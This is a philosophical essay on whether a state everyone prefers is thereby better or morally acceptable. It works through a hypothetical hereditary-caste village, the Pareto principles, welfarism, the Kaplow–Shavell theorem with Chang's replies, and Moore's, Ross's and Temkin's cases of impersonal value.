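# Can Unanimous Preference Make a State of Affairs Morally Acceptable?

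## What unanimous preference is supposed to settle

In welfare economics and moral philosophy, the Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the claim that if every member of a society strictly prefers one state of affairs to another, the first is better for that society. A state of affairs, or outcome, is a complete way things could be. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls the principle a building block of normative economics that philosophers have rarely criticised. Its critics hold that a state can be morally worse even if everyone prefers it. People also disagree about what would follow if the principle were true, since a state can be better than the alternative and still be one that nobody ought to put up with.

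In a hypothetical village, rank passes from parent to child, and nothing a person does can change it. A few families own the land and fill the council. Tenant families farm the land and pay rent in grain. The lowest-ranked families clear latrines and skin dead animals, and they may not own land, speak in council or marry into a higher rank. The alternative to this hierarchy is an open order, in which any villager may buy land, take up any trade and sit on the council. Every adult, including those in the lowest rank, strictly prefers the hierarchy. Their preferences are sincere, and nobody is threatening them.

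The example leaves open why the villagers prefer the hierarchy, how they came to prefer it, how well their lives go under it, and what they would want after a year in an open village. Different answers to these questions support different verdicts on the hierarchy.

The closest case in the literature to this village is the caste society that the political philosopher Michael Walzer discussed in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). According to Clark (2007), in *Society against societies*, Walzer held that a society is just if its members live in a way faithful to their shared understandings, so nobody can fault a caste society for falling short of egalitarian ideals from elsewhere. Kelly (2001), in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, replies that people may comply with their institutions, and find them meaningful, without those institutions being just. But Walzer's test concerns shared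 meanings, which can differ from preferences. For example, a whole village might agree on what caste duty demands while half the villagers long to escape it. Our villagers do not long to escape anything, which makes them a harder case for the critic.

### Preference, welfare and the Pareto principles

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning someone's ranking of one thing against another. "She prefers the hierarchy" is therefore a different claim from "the hierarchy is better". People who rank two states the same way have the same preference between them, whatever their motives. A tenant may favour the hierarchy because it keeps the peace, and a latrine-clearer may favour it because she believes the gods laid it down. A person strictly prefers one state to another when she ranks it higher, and weakly prefers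 it when she ranks it at least as high. She is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) uses "better for" broadly enough to cover fun as well as prudence, so if kayaking thrills you more than mountain climbing, kayaking is better for you. Even in this broad sense, a person can prefer what is worse for them. Broome prefers brushing his teeth thoroughly to a quick swish because he thinks it is good for them, but his dentist has hinted that the brushing wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers what is worse for him.

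In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, the economist Ng (1990), who equates welfare with happiness, traces such gaps to three sources. The first is ignorance or lack of foresight. The second is concern for others, as when a man with a happy life ahead of him volunteers for a mission that he knows will kill him. Ng classes everything else as irrationality, such as when a viewer keeps watching television while admitting that he would be better off getting up. The latrine-clearer who would be happier in an open village but defers to her gods would belong to this last group. She would probably not accept the label, and Ng concedes that people often do not.

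Three principles connect preferences with the goodness of states. For any two states *x* and *y*:

- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is better than *y*.
- Strong Pareto principle: if everyone weakly prefers *x* to *y*, and at least one person strictly prefers it, then *x* is better than *y*.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between *x* and *y*, they are equally good.

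The weak principle is the plain form of the Pareto principle, and it is called weak because it applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same option. If one old tenant were indifferent about the village's future, the weak principle would no longer apply, but the strong principle still would. (Mongin counts Pareto indifference as part of the strong version, while other writers treat it separately.) The villagers all strictly prefer the hierarchy, so anyone who denies that it is better must reject the weak principle, and therefore the strong one too.

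Welfarism is the view that the goodness of a state depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Economists express it with a social welfare function, a rule that gives each state a number or rank for its overall goodness. They commonly write the function as *W*(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ), where *u*ᵢ is the "utility" of person *i*. Ng distinguishes a preference version of welfarism, in which utilities represent what people prefer, from a welfare version, in which they represent how happy people are. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use "utility" in both senses, and suspects that this ambiguity has encouraged them to assume that whatever a person prefers is better for her. Mongin quotes J. de V. Graaff, a respected welfare economist of the 1950s, who made the two identical by definition.

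One can also defend the identification openly, as preferentists do. They hold that a person's welfare consists in having her preferences satisfied, usually after some correction. The correction matters because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people think that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better.

### Two premises and a hybrid

In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, the legal scholar Adler (2016) reconstructs the work on social welfare functions as an argument from preferences to welfare, and from welfare to moral goodness. It has two premises. The first is Broome's principle of personal good: if everyone is at least as well off in *x* as in *y*, and some are strictly better off, then *x* is morally better than *y*. The second is a form of preferentism: a person is at least as well off in *x* as in *y* if and only if she weakly prefers *x*, or would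 weakly prefer it, and the preference is "appropriately laundered". Laundering removes preferences that are irrelevant or objectionable for the purpose at hand. Adler himself counts only what a person would prefer if she were rational, well informed and self-interested. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, considers removing a longer list of preferences, including political, moral, altruistic and antisocial ones.

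Suppose that everyone's laundered preferences weakly favour *x* over *y*, and that one person, Ana, strictly favours *x*. By the second premise, everyone is at least as well off in *x* as in *y*. Ana does not weakly prefer *y* to *x*, so by the same premise she is not at least as well off in *y* as in *x*. She is therefore strictly better off in *x*, so by the first premise *x* is morally better. This is the strong Pareto principle for laundered preferences, which implies the weak one.

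The argument needs both premises. Without preferentism, the latrine-clearers may prefer the hierarchy but fare worse under it, so the principle of personal good would not apply, because the hierarchy would not be better for everyone. A critic who rejects the principle of personal good can accept that each villager fares better under the hierarchy and still hold that a society of fixed ranks is worse.

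The conclusion covers only the preferences that survive laundering. Suppose that the latrine-clearer favours the hierarchy solely out of religious duty. Adler's self-interest condition excludes that motive, and the preferences that remain may favour the open order. The villagers' laundered preferences could therefore conflict even if their actual preferences were unanimous, in which case the derivation would yield no verdict.

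Someone could assert the Pareto principle without deriving it from anything, but Broome thinks it would then have little to recommend it. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he calls it "an ill-begotten hybrid" of two principles that make sense separately. One is a democratic principle, which links people's preferences with what should come about. The other is a principle of general good, which links what is good for individuals with what is good overall. The Pareto principle instead links people's preferences with what is good overall, and Broome sees nothing that connects the two.

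Broome's later book describes a case in which everyone prefers the worse option. A flood is certain to ruin the farmers on one side of a river valley and enrich those on the other, who will have lost their competitors. Engineering works would prevent the flood and leave everyone modestly prosperous after tax. Broome asks readers to adjust the details until they are sure that building the works is better. But every farmer expects the river to spare her own side, so they all prefer not to build. Laundering their preferences would not change this, because Broome stipulates that the farmers are already rational and well informed, and there is no objectively correct probability for them to have missed.

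Broome is "inclined to think" that the government should not build the works, since everyone is against them. He sees no contradiction in holding that the government ought to choose the worse option. Any democrat who has lost a vote similarly thinks both that the other side's policy is worse and that the government should carry it out. In the village's case, one could want the hierarchy to stay, out of respect for the people who live in it, and still believe that the open order is better.

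Mongin draws a related distinction, with three principles instead of Broome's two. Each gives the Pareto principle some of its appeal, but in his view none is the Pareto principle itself.

Votes fall under democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. Voting for something is different from preferring it. Mongin imagines a candidate whom everyone elects for strategic reasons, although some voters prefer one rival and others prefer another. The election is legitimate, but the voters do not unanimously prefer the winner. The same could happen in the village if the council held a ballot and each family voted for the hierarchy to please its patrons.

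The economists' doctrine of consumer sovereignty concerns tastes, and Mongin doubts that tastes carry much weight. He prefers reading to gymnastics, but this does not show that he should skip gymnastics, and it gives him no claim on public money for libraries. He sees no reason why a taste should gain such force merely because everyone shares it.

Mongin thinks that what he calls the principle of compatible welfare, which favours whatever gives all members of society more welfare, deserves serious consideration, though he does not think it beyond dispute. But the principle concerns welfare, which can differ from preference. Mongin prefers to go on smoking, even though stopping would be better for him on the whole. A society of such smokers could unanimously prefer a state in which each of them is worse off.

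Mongin finds no defence within economics of the remaining principle, on which preferences count simply as preferences. He quotes Paul Samuelson, a founder of modern welfare economics, observing that societies rarely accept this principle in its extreme form. They do not let sane adults eat and drink whatever they think best, or let people sell themselves. Broome would drop the hybrid, whereas Mongin leaves room for a unanimity principle about preferences, provided that the observer also knows people's reasons for them and takes those into account. On his view, a visitor who learned only that every villager prefers the hierarchy would not yet have grounds for ranking it above the open order.

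### Three meanings of "impersonal"

People who consider the hierarchy worse despite the villagers' preference often call their judgement impersonal. The word has several meanings, which commit a critic to very different claims.

It can mean impartiality between persons. Broome defines this as the condition that a distribution of welfare is exactly as good as any rearrangement of the same levels among the same people. If a landowner, a tenant and a latrine-clearer have welfare levels of 9, 5 and 2, then (9, 5, 2) is as good as (2, 5, 9). Impartiality alone does not settle whether either distribution is better or worse than (5, 5, 5), and it gives no reason to overrule a preference that all three people share.

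To evaluate a state impersonally is to judge it from a detached position instead of from the position of any member. Adler describes two well-known versions. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, has unlimited imagination, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Peter Railton asks what people in general would disapprove of if they had full information and considered everyone's well-being impartially. Either kind of judge may care only about how well the villagers' lives go, and so could side with the villagers if they turned out to fare better under the hierarchy.

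Impersonal value, a more radical idea, is value that makes a state better without making it better for anyone. A critic who holds that equality makes a village better, even if no one in it is better off, is appealing to impersonal value and rejecting welfarism. Ng denies that impersonal value exists. He starts from the thought that nothing would matter morally in a world without conscious beings, extends it to a world whose beings perceive but never feel pleasure or pain, and concludes that in our world, too, only effects on feelings ultimately matter. The last step is doubtful. Equality between people requires people, so a lifeless world would lack it whether or not the value of equality lies in anyone's feelings.

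### Better, acceptable, and open to interference

Even if the Pareto principle is true and the hierarchy is better than the open order, it does not follow that the hierarchy is acceptable. The better of two bad states may still be one that people have decisive moral reason to object to. A state can also be worse than an alternative without being morally unacceptable, as when a village chooses an inferior site for its well. So an argument about which state is better needs something more, perhaps an account of what people owe one another, before it bears on acceptability.

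Whether outsiders may interfere is a separate question. Kelly argues for minimum standards of justice that hold across societies, which people can use both to assess the regime they live under and to reason about whether intervention in another society is permissible. A neighbouring town might judge the village unjust and still be wrong to send in its constables, because they would do harm or because the town has no right to rule there. I suspect much of the reluctance to criticise a contented hierarchy is a reluctance to interfere with it.

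### Why defer to unanimity

There is still a serious case for taking the villagers at their word. A woman who has cleared latrines for thirty years knows how hard the work is on her, what standing she has among her own people, and which festivals and obligations would vanish with the old order. A visitor sees little beyond the rule against owning land. Her tastes and attachments also help to determine what is good for her, as Broome allows in the kayaking case. Her preference is therefore good evidence about her welfare. But the evidence is lopsided because, after thirty years under the hierarchy, she knows far more about it than about the open order.

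Overriding her would also be disrespectful, even if she were mistaken, because it would treat a competent adult as someone whose life others may arrange. Ng accepts much of this, although he thinks that only happiness matters in the end. When people do not recognise their own preferences as irrational, he would respect those preferences on practical liberal grounds, and he worries that doing otherwise would foster illiberal policies. His argument supports treating people this way but does not show that they fare well.

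Unanimity also seems to leave no one with a complaint. Most disputes about how to arrange a society have losers, and a moral theory has to settle whether their objections are fair. Nobody in the village objects to the hierarchy, but moving to the open order would give everyone something to object to, for the sake of an ideal that none of them holds. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell use a similar idea in a theorem against standards that give weight to anything besides welfare. The absence of complaints is probably the strongest reason for deference, because the critic has to name someone whom the hierarchy wrongs. But a person can have grounds for complaint and never complain. If the latrine-clearers' lives go badly, their contentment does not remove those grounds unless preferentism is true.

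Finally, an outsider who condemns the village needs some authority to do so. In *Local Justice*, a review of Walzer's book, Scanlon describes the view that shared values can bind a people without any rational defence, simply because the people see them as theirs. Kelly asks why those who hold unpopular views should accept the dominant morality. That is a good question for most societies, but a unanimous village has no such people. Clark's objection applies even there, because he argues that bounded societies with sealed sets of meanings do not exist, only overlapping networks of trade, religion, language and power. The villagers presumably sell grain and worship alongside people who live differently, so the critic may not be entirely an outsider.

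A decision can in any case have authority and still be wrong. Walzer observes that juries sometimes make mistakes even when their members are disinterested and unanimous. A verdict's authority comes from the jury system, not from its being true. The villagers may likewise have the authority to keep their hierarchy and be wrong about its merits.

### Where the inference can fail

Getting from "everyone prefers it" to "it is acceptable" therefore takes several steps, and a critic of the village could object to any of them.

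1. From what people say or vote for to what they prefer. The example grants this step by stipulation; real villages seldom offer such assurance.
2. From the preferences people have to preferences that deserve weight. The villagers might agree only because their beliefs conflict, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity, or some might favour the hierarchy out of malice. The latrine-clearers might have adaptive preferences, having learned to place little value on what they could never get. Whether the preferences would survive full information and time to reflect is uncertain too.
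3. From those preferences to welfare. This is preferentism, and it fails if a life can go badly for someone who would, even on reflection, choose it.
4. From everyone's welfare to the goodness of the state. This is the principle of personal good, and it fails if there is impersonal value weighty enough to outweigh a gain to everyone.
5. From better to acceptable. Here the critic can concede every earlier step and argue that the hierarchy violates rights, or that preferring an arrangement is not the same as consenting to it.

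Broome's democratic principle avoids the middle items on this list because it goes directly from preferences to what should come about. Its weak point is who has to agree. The adults of the village are unanimous, but rank passes from parent to child, and the children who will inherit the lowest rank have not yet formed a preference about it.

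## The proof that other standards can make everyone worse off

The critic who condemns fixed ranks even if every villager fares better under them opposes a unanimous preference. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that anyone else who gives weight to something besides people's welfare must also, in some possible case, rank one state above another that everybody prefers.

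The two legal economists used this argument against several familiar ideas: that rewards should follow merit, that the punishment should fit the crime, that people in similar positions should pay equal taxes, and that policymakers should consider people's capabilities instead of their utilities. They think the conflict with unanimous preference discredits these ideas.

### From equal utilities to a conflict

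The theorem applies to social welfare functions that assign a real number to every complete description of the world. It assumes there is at least one good that everyone wants more of, and that the function is continuous in that good. Continuity means that a small enough change in how much people have of the good changes the number by as little as you like.

The proof has four steps. The names of the states come from *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2000), a less technical account that appeared while the theorem was still a working paper.

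1. Take a function that does not depend on utilities alone. There must be two states, Fair and Unfair, in which each person has exactly the same utility but Fair scores higher. If there were no such pair, the utilities would always be enough to fix the score, and the function would be welfarist after all.
2. Give everyone in Unfair slightly more of the good that they all want, and call the result Unfair-II.
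3. By continuity, if the extra amount is small enough, the score rises by less than the gap between Fair and Unfair. Fair therefore still scores higher than Unfair-II.
4. Everyone has more utility in Unfair-II than in Unfair, and the same utility in Unfair as in Fair. So everyone prefers Unfair-II to Fair, while the function ranks Fair higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle.

Kaplow and Shavell illustrate the steps with compensation for accidents. In Fair, wrongdoers compensate their victims. In Unfair, they pay higher fines instead and social insurance covers the victims, so nobody is better or worse off than in Fair. Unfair-II is a version of Unfair that is slightly cheaper to run, which saves each person perhaps a penny.

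Suppose, for example, that a society consists of Ana and Ben. Its standard is their total utility, minus 10 if punishments do not fit crimes.

| State | Do punishments fit crimes? | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Yes | (50, 50) | 100 |
| Unfair | No | (50, 50) | 90 |
| Unfair-II | No | (51, 51) | 92 |

Ana and Ben both prefer Unfair-II to Fair, yet Fair scores 8 points higher. A smaller penalty would not remove the conflict. If the penalty were 0.01, an unfair state that gave Ana and Ben each an extra 0.004 would still score below Fair.

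The same arithmetic limits how much everyone can lose. With a penalty of 10, an unfair state scores above Fair whenever Ana and Ben each gain more than 5. Only a standard that put fairness above any amount of utility would allow unlimited losses. The theorem proves that a conflict exists, but the conflict may be small, and someone who cares about fitting punishments might think they are worth a small loss to everyone.

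Whether anyone is worse off depends on what the utilities represent. Kaplow and Shavell use "utility" and "well-being" as synonyms, and they count people's tastes for fairness as part of utility. If the utilities represent only preferences, a standard that ranks Fair higher favours a state that everyone likes less, which is a milder objection than making everyone worse off. The proof is valid on either reading, but inferring "everyone is worse off in Fair" from "everyone prefers Unfair-II" requires preferentism.

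Kaplow and Shavell also have a simpler argument for cases in which everyone is in the same position. Suppose all drivers are equally likely to injure or be injured, and face the same burden of taking care and the same harm from a crash. If one accident rule is fairer but another would produce more well-being overall, the fairer rule must leave every driver worse off by the same amount. This argument does not rely on continuity. Such cases are rare, but Kaplow and Shavell think they are important because people who apply the Golden Rule, Kant's categorical imperative or choice behind a "veil of ignorance" must test principles as if everyone were similarly placed. Landowners and latrine-clearers are not similarly placed, so only the general theorem covers the village.

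### Using fairness to break ties

The general theorem does not cover every standard that gives fairness a role. Suppose Ana and Ben's society ranks states by total utility and considers whether punishments fit crimes only to break exact ties. Fair ranks above Unfair, because both have a total of 100 and only Fair has fitting punishments. Unfair-II has a total of 102 and ranks above both. This rule never violates the weak Pareto principle, because if everyone prefers one state to another, the preferred state has a higher total. Yet the rule is not welfarist, since it ranks Fair and Unfair differently although everyone's utility is the same in both.

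The proof does not cover this rule because the rule is not continuous. Unfair ranks below Fair, but it would rank above Fair if each person had an extra billionth of a unit. If totals can vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers to states can represent the rule. Each possible total would need its own gap on the number line between the numbers for its fair and unfair versions. There are uncountably many totals, but the number line can contain only countably many non-overlapping gaps.

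Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, uses tie-breaking to show that the weak Pareto principle does not by itself imply welfarism. Kaplow and Shavell reply that they would not take seriously a notion of fairness that mattered only in literal ties. In their view, continuity requires only that fairness have more than infinitesimal weight. Their proof would still hold if the standard gave a saving a trillion times the weight of fairness, or any other finite multiple. They add that moral theories with absolute priorities usually put something like justice above costs, whereas the tie-breaking rule puts the smallest saving above any amount of justice.

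As Chang points out, continuity also excludes some purely welfarist theories. The leximin rule ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person, and considers the next-worst-off only if the worst-off are equally well off. It ranks (5, 9) above (5, 7), but adding any amount to both utilities in (5, 7), however small, reverses the ranking, so (5.01, 7.01) ranks above (5, 9). Leximin is coherent, though it may be mistaken, so logic alone does not require continuity. This does little to support the tie-breaking rule, however, because exact ties hardly ever occur, and people who want punishments to fit crimes want this even when other things are at stake.

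### Giving the Pareto principle priority

Chang has a better candidate, in which fairness matters whenever people's preferences conflict. He argues that any plausible theory of fairness contains several principles and needs rules for which take priority. Such a theory can include the Pareto principle and rank it first.

One rule for choosing among a finite set of feasible states starts with the fairest. If there is no other state that everyone prefers to it, the rule selects it. Otherwise, the rule keeps only the states that everyone prefers to it and repeats the process, starting with the fairest of them. In effect, each person has a claim to the fairest outcome, and they can all give it up together for something they all prefer.

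Suppose that Ana and Ben can have Fair, Unfair-II or a third state, Lopsided, in which punishments do not fit crimes and their utilities are (70, 40). Chang's procedure starts from Fair. Both prefer Unfair-II to Fair, but Ben does not prefer Lopsided to Fair, so the procedure selects Unfair-II. A rule that maximised total utility would select Lopsided, where the total is 110. Fairness sets a minimum for Ben's utility in Chang's procedure, even though the final choice is not the fairest state.

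Chang reasons that principles of fairness exist to settle whose interests should give way. When preferences are unanimous, there is no such dispute, and imposing fairness would serve nobody. This answers the charge of "rule worship", which the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart made against people who follow a rule even when this leads to avoidable suffering.

Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a trivial change in the facts should decide whether fairness counts. Imagine a reform that benefits everyone, though Ben gains only a penny, and a variant that is identical except that Ben loses a penny. On Chang's view, fairness has no bearing on the first reform but may rule out the variant. Chang replies that only the variant makes somebody lose for the sake of others. That seems a reasonable answer, since any theory on which it matters who loses will treat a small loss differently from a small gain.

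Like tie-breaking, the priority rule violates continuity, because a tiny gain shared by everyone can move a state above a much fairer one in the ranking. It also violates independence, the condition that the ranking of two states should depend only on facts about those two. Suppose there are three possible penal codes. Exact matches each penalty closely to the crime, Rough sorts crimes into a few broad bands, and Flat imposes the same fine for everything.

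| Code | Fairness | Utilities (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Most fair | (50, 50) |
| Rough | Less fair | (60, 40) |
| Flat | Least fair | (51, 51) |

If the courts lack the staff to run Exact, the choice is between Rough and Flat. Ana prefers Rough and Ben prefers Flat, so the procedure selects Rough, the fairer code. Now suppose the courts hire more staff and Exact becomes feasible. The procedure then starts with Exact, the fairest code. Ana and Ben both prefer Flat to Exact, but only Ana prefers Rough to Exact, so the procedure selects Flat. Making Exact available has reversed the order of Rough and Flat, even though Exact is not selected.

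Chang cannot avoid such reversals by comparing the codes in pairs. Exact ranks above Rough, and Rough above Flat, because each is fairer than the next, but Flat ranks above Exact because everyone prefers it. The pairwise rankings would therefore form a cycle.

Kaplow and Shavell call this "absurd". They argue that someone with a complete and correct moral view can't hold that Rough is better or worse than Flat depending on which other options are available. They add that people would need to find out whether regimes nobody will choose are feasible, and that some might spend money on making a regime feasible only to shift the decision. Chang answers that what people can claim depends on what is available, so the range of options properly affects what they would accept in exchange. Ben, for example, has a claim to Exact only if the courts can run it.

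Chang's answer works better as an account of what to choose than of which state is better. Ben plausibly has a stronger bargaining position when Exact is feasible, but it is harder to believe that Flat itself becomes a better state when nothing about it or Rough has changed. Anyone who shares Broome's view that people's preferences bear on what should come about, and not on what is good overall, could welcome Chang's procedure as a rule for governments and still deny that it ranks states by their goodness.

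In practice, Chang expects his rule to give almost the same results as fairness alone. In a large population, somebody will nearly always prefer the fairest option, perhaps because they believe in the standard behind it. Kaplow and Shavell agree that one policy will rarely be better for everyone, but they consider this irrelevant to whether a criterion is sound.

The village is, by stipulation, one of the rare cases. Every villager prefers the hierarchy, so Chang's rule selects it over the open order when those are the only options, even if the open order is fairer. His theory therefore doesn't help the critic, because it reconciles fairness with the Pareto principle by letting the Pareto principle override fairness in the kind of case she cares about.

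### One society or many

Chang's procedure gives up both continuity and independence, but he notes that a standard can also avoid welfarism by giving up independence alone. Suppose that Ana has worked hard all her life and Ben has not, so society counts her utility twice and scores each state as 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are Ana's and Ben's utilities. Their work histories are the same in every state, so within this society the ranking depends only on utilities. It is also continuous and obeys the Pareto principle. In another society, where Ben was the hard worker, the score would be *a* + 2*b*. The utilities (60, 40) rank above (45, 60) in Ana's society, by 160 to 150, but below them in Ben's, by 140 to 165.

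Whether this scheme is welfarist depends on the definition. In a comment on the 2001 article, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted that the theorem holds for a single society with one fixed set of individual utility functions. But they pointed out that social choice theorists use "welfarism" for a stronger requirement, that the ranking of utilities be the same in every possible society. The scheme that favours hard workers fails this requirement, although it never conflicts with the Pareto principle. To rule it out, Kaplow and Shavell would need further assumptions, including independence.

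In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed with this but called it irrelevant to their purpose, because the standards they set out to criticise already fail the test within one society. Someone who thinks that punishments should fit crimes is not indifferent between a regime where they fit and one where they never do, even if the same people have identical utilities in both. The reply succeeds for those standards, and it also covers the critic of the village, who is comparing two possible futures for the same villagers. But the phrase "any non-welfarist method" is accurate only on the narrower definition.

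An older result in social choice theory covers all possible societies at once. Versions of it date from the 1970s, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, prove a more general one. Their version concerns rules that take in facts about people's utilities and any other facts, and produce a ranking. They show that a rule must be welfarist if it meets three conditions:

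- Unlimited domain: the rule yields a ranking for every logically possible combination of utilities and other facts.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone's utility is the same in two states, they are equally good.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two states depends only on the utilities and other facts in those two.

Independence allows a ranking to depend on facts about fairness, but these facts end up having no effect on it. To see why, treat the options *x* and *y* as labels to which we can attach different facts. Suppose that utilities are (60, 40) in *x* and (45, 60) in *y*, that punishments fit crimes in *x* but not in *y*, and that the rule ranks *x* higher. Could the ranking change if the utilities stayed the same but punishments fit crimes in *y* and not in *x*?

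1. Introduce two more options. Let *z* have the same utilities as *x*, and *w* the same as *y*, but let punishments fit crimes in *w* and not in *z*. Unlimited domain guarantees that the rule can rank this case, and by independence *x* still ranks above *y*.
2. By Pareto indifference, *x* is exactly as good as *z*, and *y* is exactly as good as *w*. So *z* ranks above *w*.
3. Now reverse the facts about punishment in *x* and *y*, and leave *z* and *w* as they are. By independence, *z* still ranks above *w*. By Pareto indifference, *x* is still exactly as good as *z*, and *y* as *w*. So *x* still ranks above *y*.

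Reversing the facts about punishment made no difference, and the same argument works for any other fact besides utility. (With only three options the proof is longer, but the result is the same.)

Someone might object that unlimited domain includes cases that could hardly occur, such as a village in which latrine-clearers have the best lives. Blackorby and colleagues consider a similar worry, that extreme disabilities may limit how well a life can go. They answer that unlikely cases are still useful for testing a principle.

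Pareto indifference is the more contentious condition. Blackorby and colleagues defend it by arguing that one state can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person, an idea they credit to the political theorist Robert Goodin. But anyone who thinks that a fitting punishment makes a state better even if it benefits no one already rejects this idea. For them, the welfarism theorem supports one disputed claim with another.

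Kaplow and Shavell's theorem is more troubling because it starts from the weak Pareto principle, which many people accept without accepting Pareto indifference. The theorem also assumes that the scoring function is continuous. Suppose two states with identical utilities had different scores. If everyone in the lower-scoring state gained a small enough amount, that state would still score lower even though everyone would be better off in it, which violates the weak principle. So a continuous function that always obeys the weak principle must give equal scores to states with equal utilities, which is welfarism within a single society.

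### Which claim to give up

Kaplow and Shavell proved that no standard can satisfy both the weak Pareto principle and continuity while giving independent weight to anything besides utility. Anyone who keeps continuity must therefore choose between fairness and the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell would give up fairness, but they acknowledge that logic alone cannot demonstrate a normative conclusion. The economist Amartya Sen examined a related conflict, between the Pareto principle and individual liberty, and concluded instead that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule.

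Kaplow and Shavell argue against fairness on the grounds that many notions of it seem to express concern for people who might be treated unfairly, yet following those notions consistently can make everyone worse off, including those same people. This is a strong objection to anyone who values fairness only as a form of protection. It has much less force against a retributivist who thinks that a murderer's punishment should fit his crime whether or not this benefits anybody. She never claimed that fitting punishments serve people's interests, so it should not surprise her that they can make everyone worse off.

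Kaplow and Shavell also try to explain why fairness appeals to people, themselves included, if it has no independent weight. People may have a taste for fair treatment, and so be better off when they get it. Fairness can be a useful guide to policies that promote welfare, as when having to compensate victims deters carelessness. And teaching fairness makes people less opportunistic in everyday life. These explanations are plausible, but similar ones could explain the appeal of the Pareto principle. People usually know a good deal about their own lives, and officials who override everyone's preferences usually do harm, so deferring to unanimity is a good habit even if unanimity is sometimes wrong. The intuition that what everyone prefers must be better can therefore be explained away as a useful habit if the intuition that punishments should fit crimes can.

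The decision therefore depends on how confident someone is in each claim, and on the cases that support it. Almost everyone would agree that if Ana and Ben both prefer tea to coffee, and nothing else is at stake, it is better for them to have tea. The weak Pareto principle extends this verdict to every pair of states, including those that involve villages with hereditary latrine-clearers. A critic may doubt that extension more than she doubts that the hierarchy is worse. She can then accept every step of the proof and still reject the principle, but she will have to explain what makes the hierarchy worse if it is not worse for anyone who lives there.

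## Values that are good for no one

One possible explanation is that equality of rank has impersonal value. The open order could then be better than the hierarchy even if it made life slightly worse for every villager, including the latrine-clearers. People who reject this explanation usually accept the person-affecting claim that a state can be worse only if it is worse for someone.

Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, distinguishes two versions of the claim. On the overall version, one state is better than another, all things considered, only if it is better for at least one person. On the in-a-respect version, one state can be better than another in even one respect only if it is better for at least one person. The second version is more demanding, because a state that is better overall must be better in some respect.

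The difference matters because only an overall verdict can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose for now that everyone prefers whatever is better for them. Someone who thinks that equality is worth something, but never enough to justify making everyone worse off, rejects the in-a-respect version but can still accept the weak Pareto principle.

### Unseen beauty

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that he did. He asks readers to imagine a world with everything they most admire on earth, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world they can, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world, or ever could. Moore held that it is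 better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better.

Moore argued that if unseen beauty makes a world even slightly better, then Sidgwick was wrong to confine ultimate value to human happiness and excellence. He agreed that people who enjoyed the beautiful world would make it better still, but he thought its beauty would continue to add some value of its own.

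Moore soon gave up most of this view. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he concedes to Sidgwick that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he implicitly denies in his *Ethics* (1912) that beauty has any value on its own, because he holds that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness.

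Moore's worlds are empty, so they cannot test a principle about what inhabitants prefer. But suppose that a hundred people live in a sealed valley and will never learn what lies beyond it. Each of them would get an extra pinch of salt a year if the land outside were a heap of filth instead of a beautiful landscape. Anyone who gives unseen beauty a fixed weight, however small, must say that the landscape is better overall if the benefit of the salt is smaller still. That verdict contradicts a unanimous preference, as the continuity argument implies. But Moore came to think the value of unseen beauty negligible, and a negligible value could only justify negligible losses, so it would not help anyone who wants to condemn hereditary rank.

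### Virtue and desert

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross compares pairs of inhabited worlds. In one comparison, the two worlds contain equal amounts of pleasure, but everyone in the first is virtuous and everyone in the second is vicious. In another, the worlds contain equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain, but in the first the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, while in the second the reverse is true. Ross expects nearly everyone to agree that the first world is better in both comparisons.

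The comparison about desert is less of a threat to the person-affecting claim than it may seem. Suppose a kind person has a welfare level of 80 and a cruel person 20 in the just world, and these levels are swapped in the unjust one. The just world is then better for someone, namely the kind person. Ross's verdict instead conflicts with impartiality in Broome's sense, which implies that rearranging the same welfare levels among people leaves a world equally good.

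Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends equality, has a case that avoids this problem. He attacks what he calls "the Slogan", which Adler states as the claim that one outcome can be better than another in some respect only if it is better for someone in some respect. In Temkin's case of saints and sinners, the saints might have a welfare level of 60 whatever happens, while the sinners have either 90 or 30. Temkin thinks there is something bad about the sinners having 90, and so faring better than the saints, even though it benefits the sinners and leaves the saints no worse off.

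This is a plausible objection to the in-a-respect version of the claim. But the case would contradict a unanimous preference only if the saints became worse off too. Few people would think it better overall for the saints to fall from 60 to 59 just so that the sinners could fall from 90 to 30.

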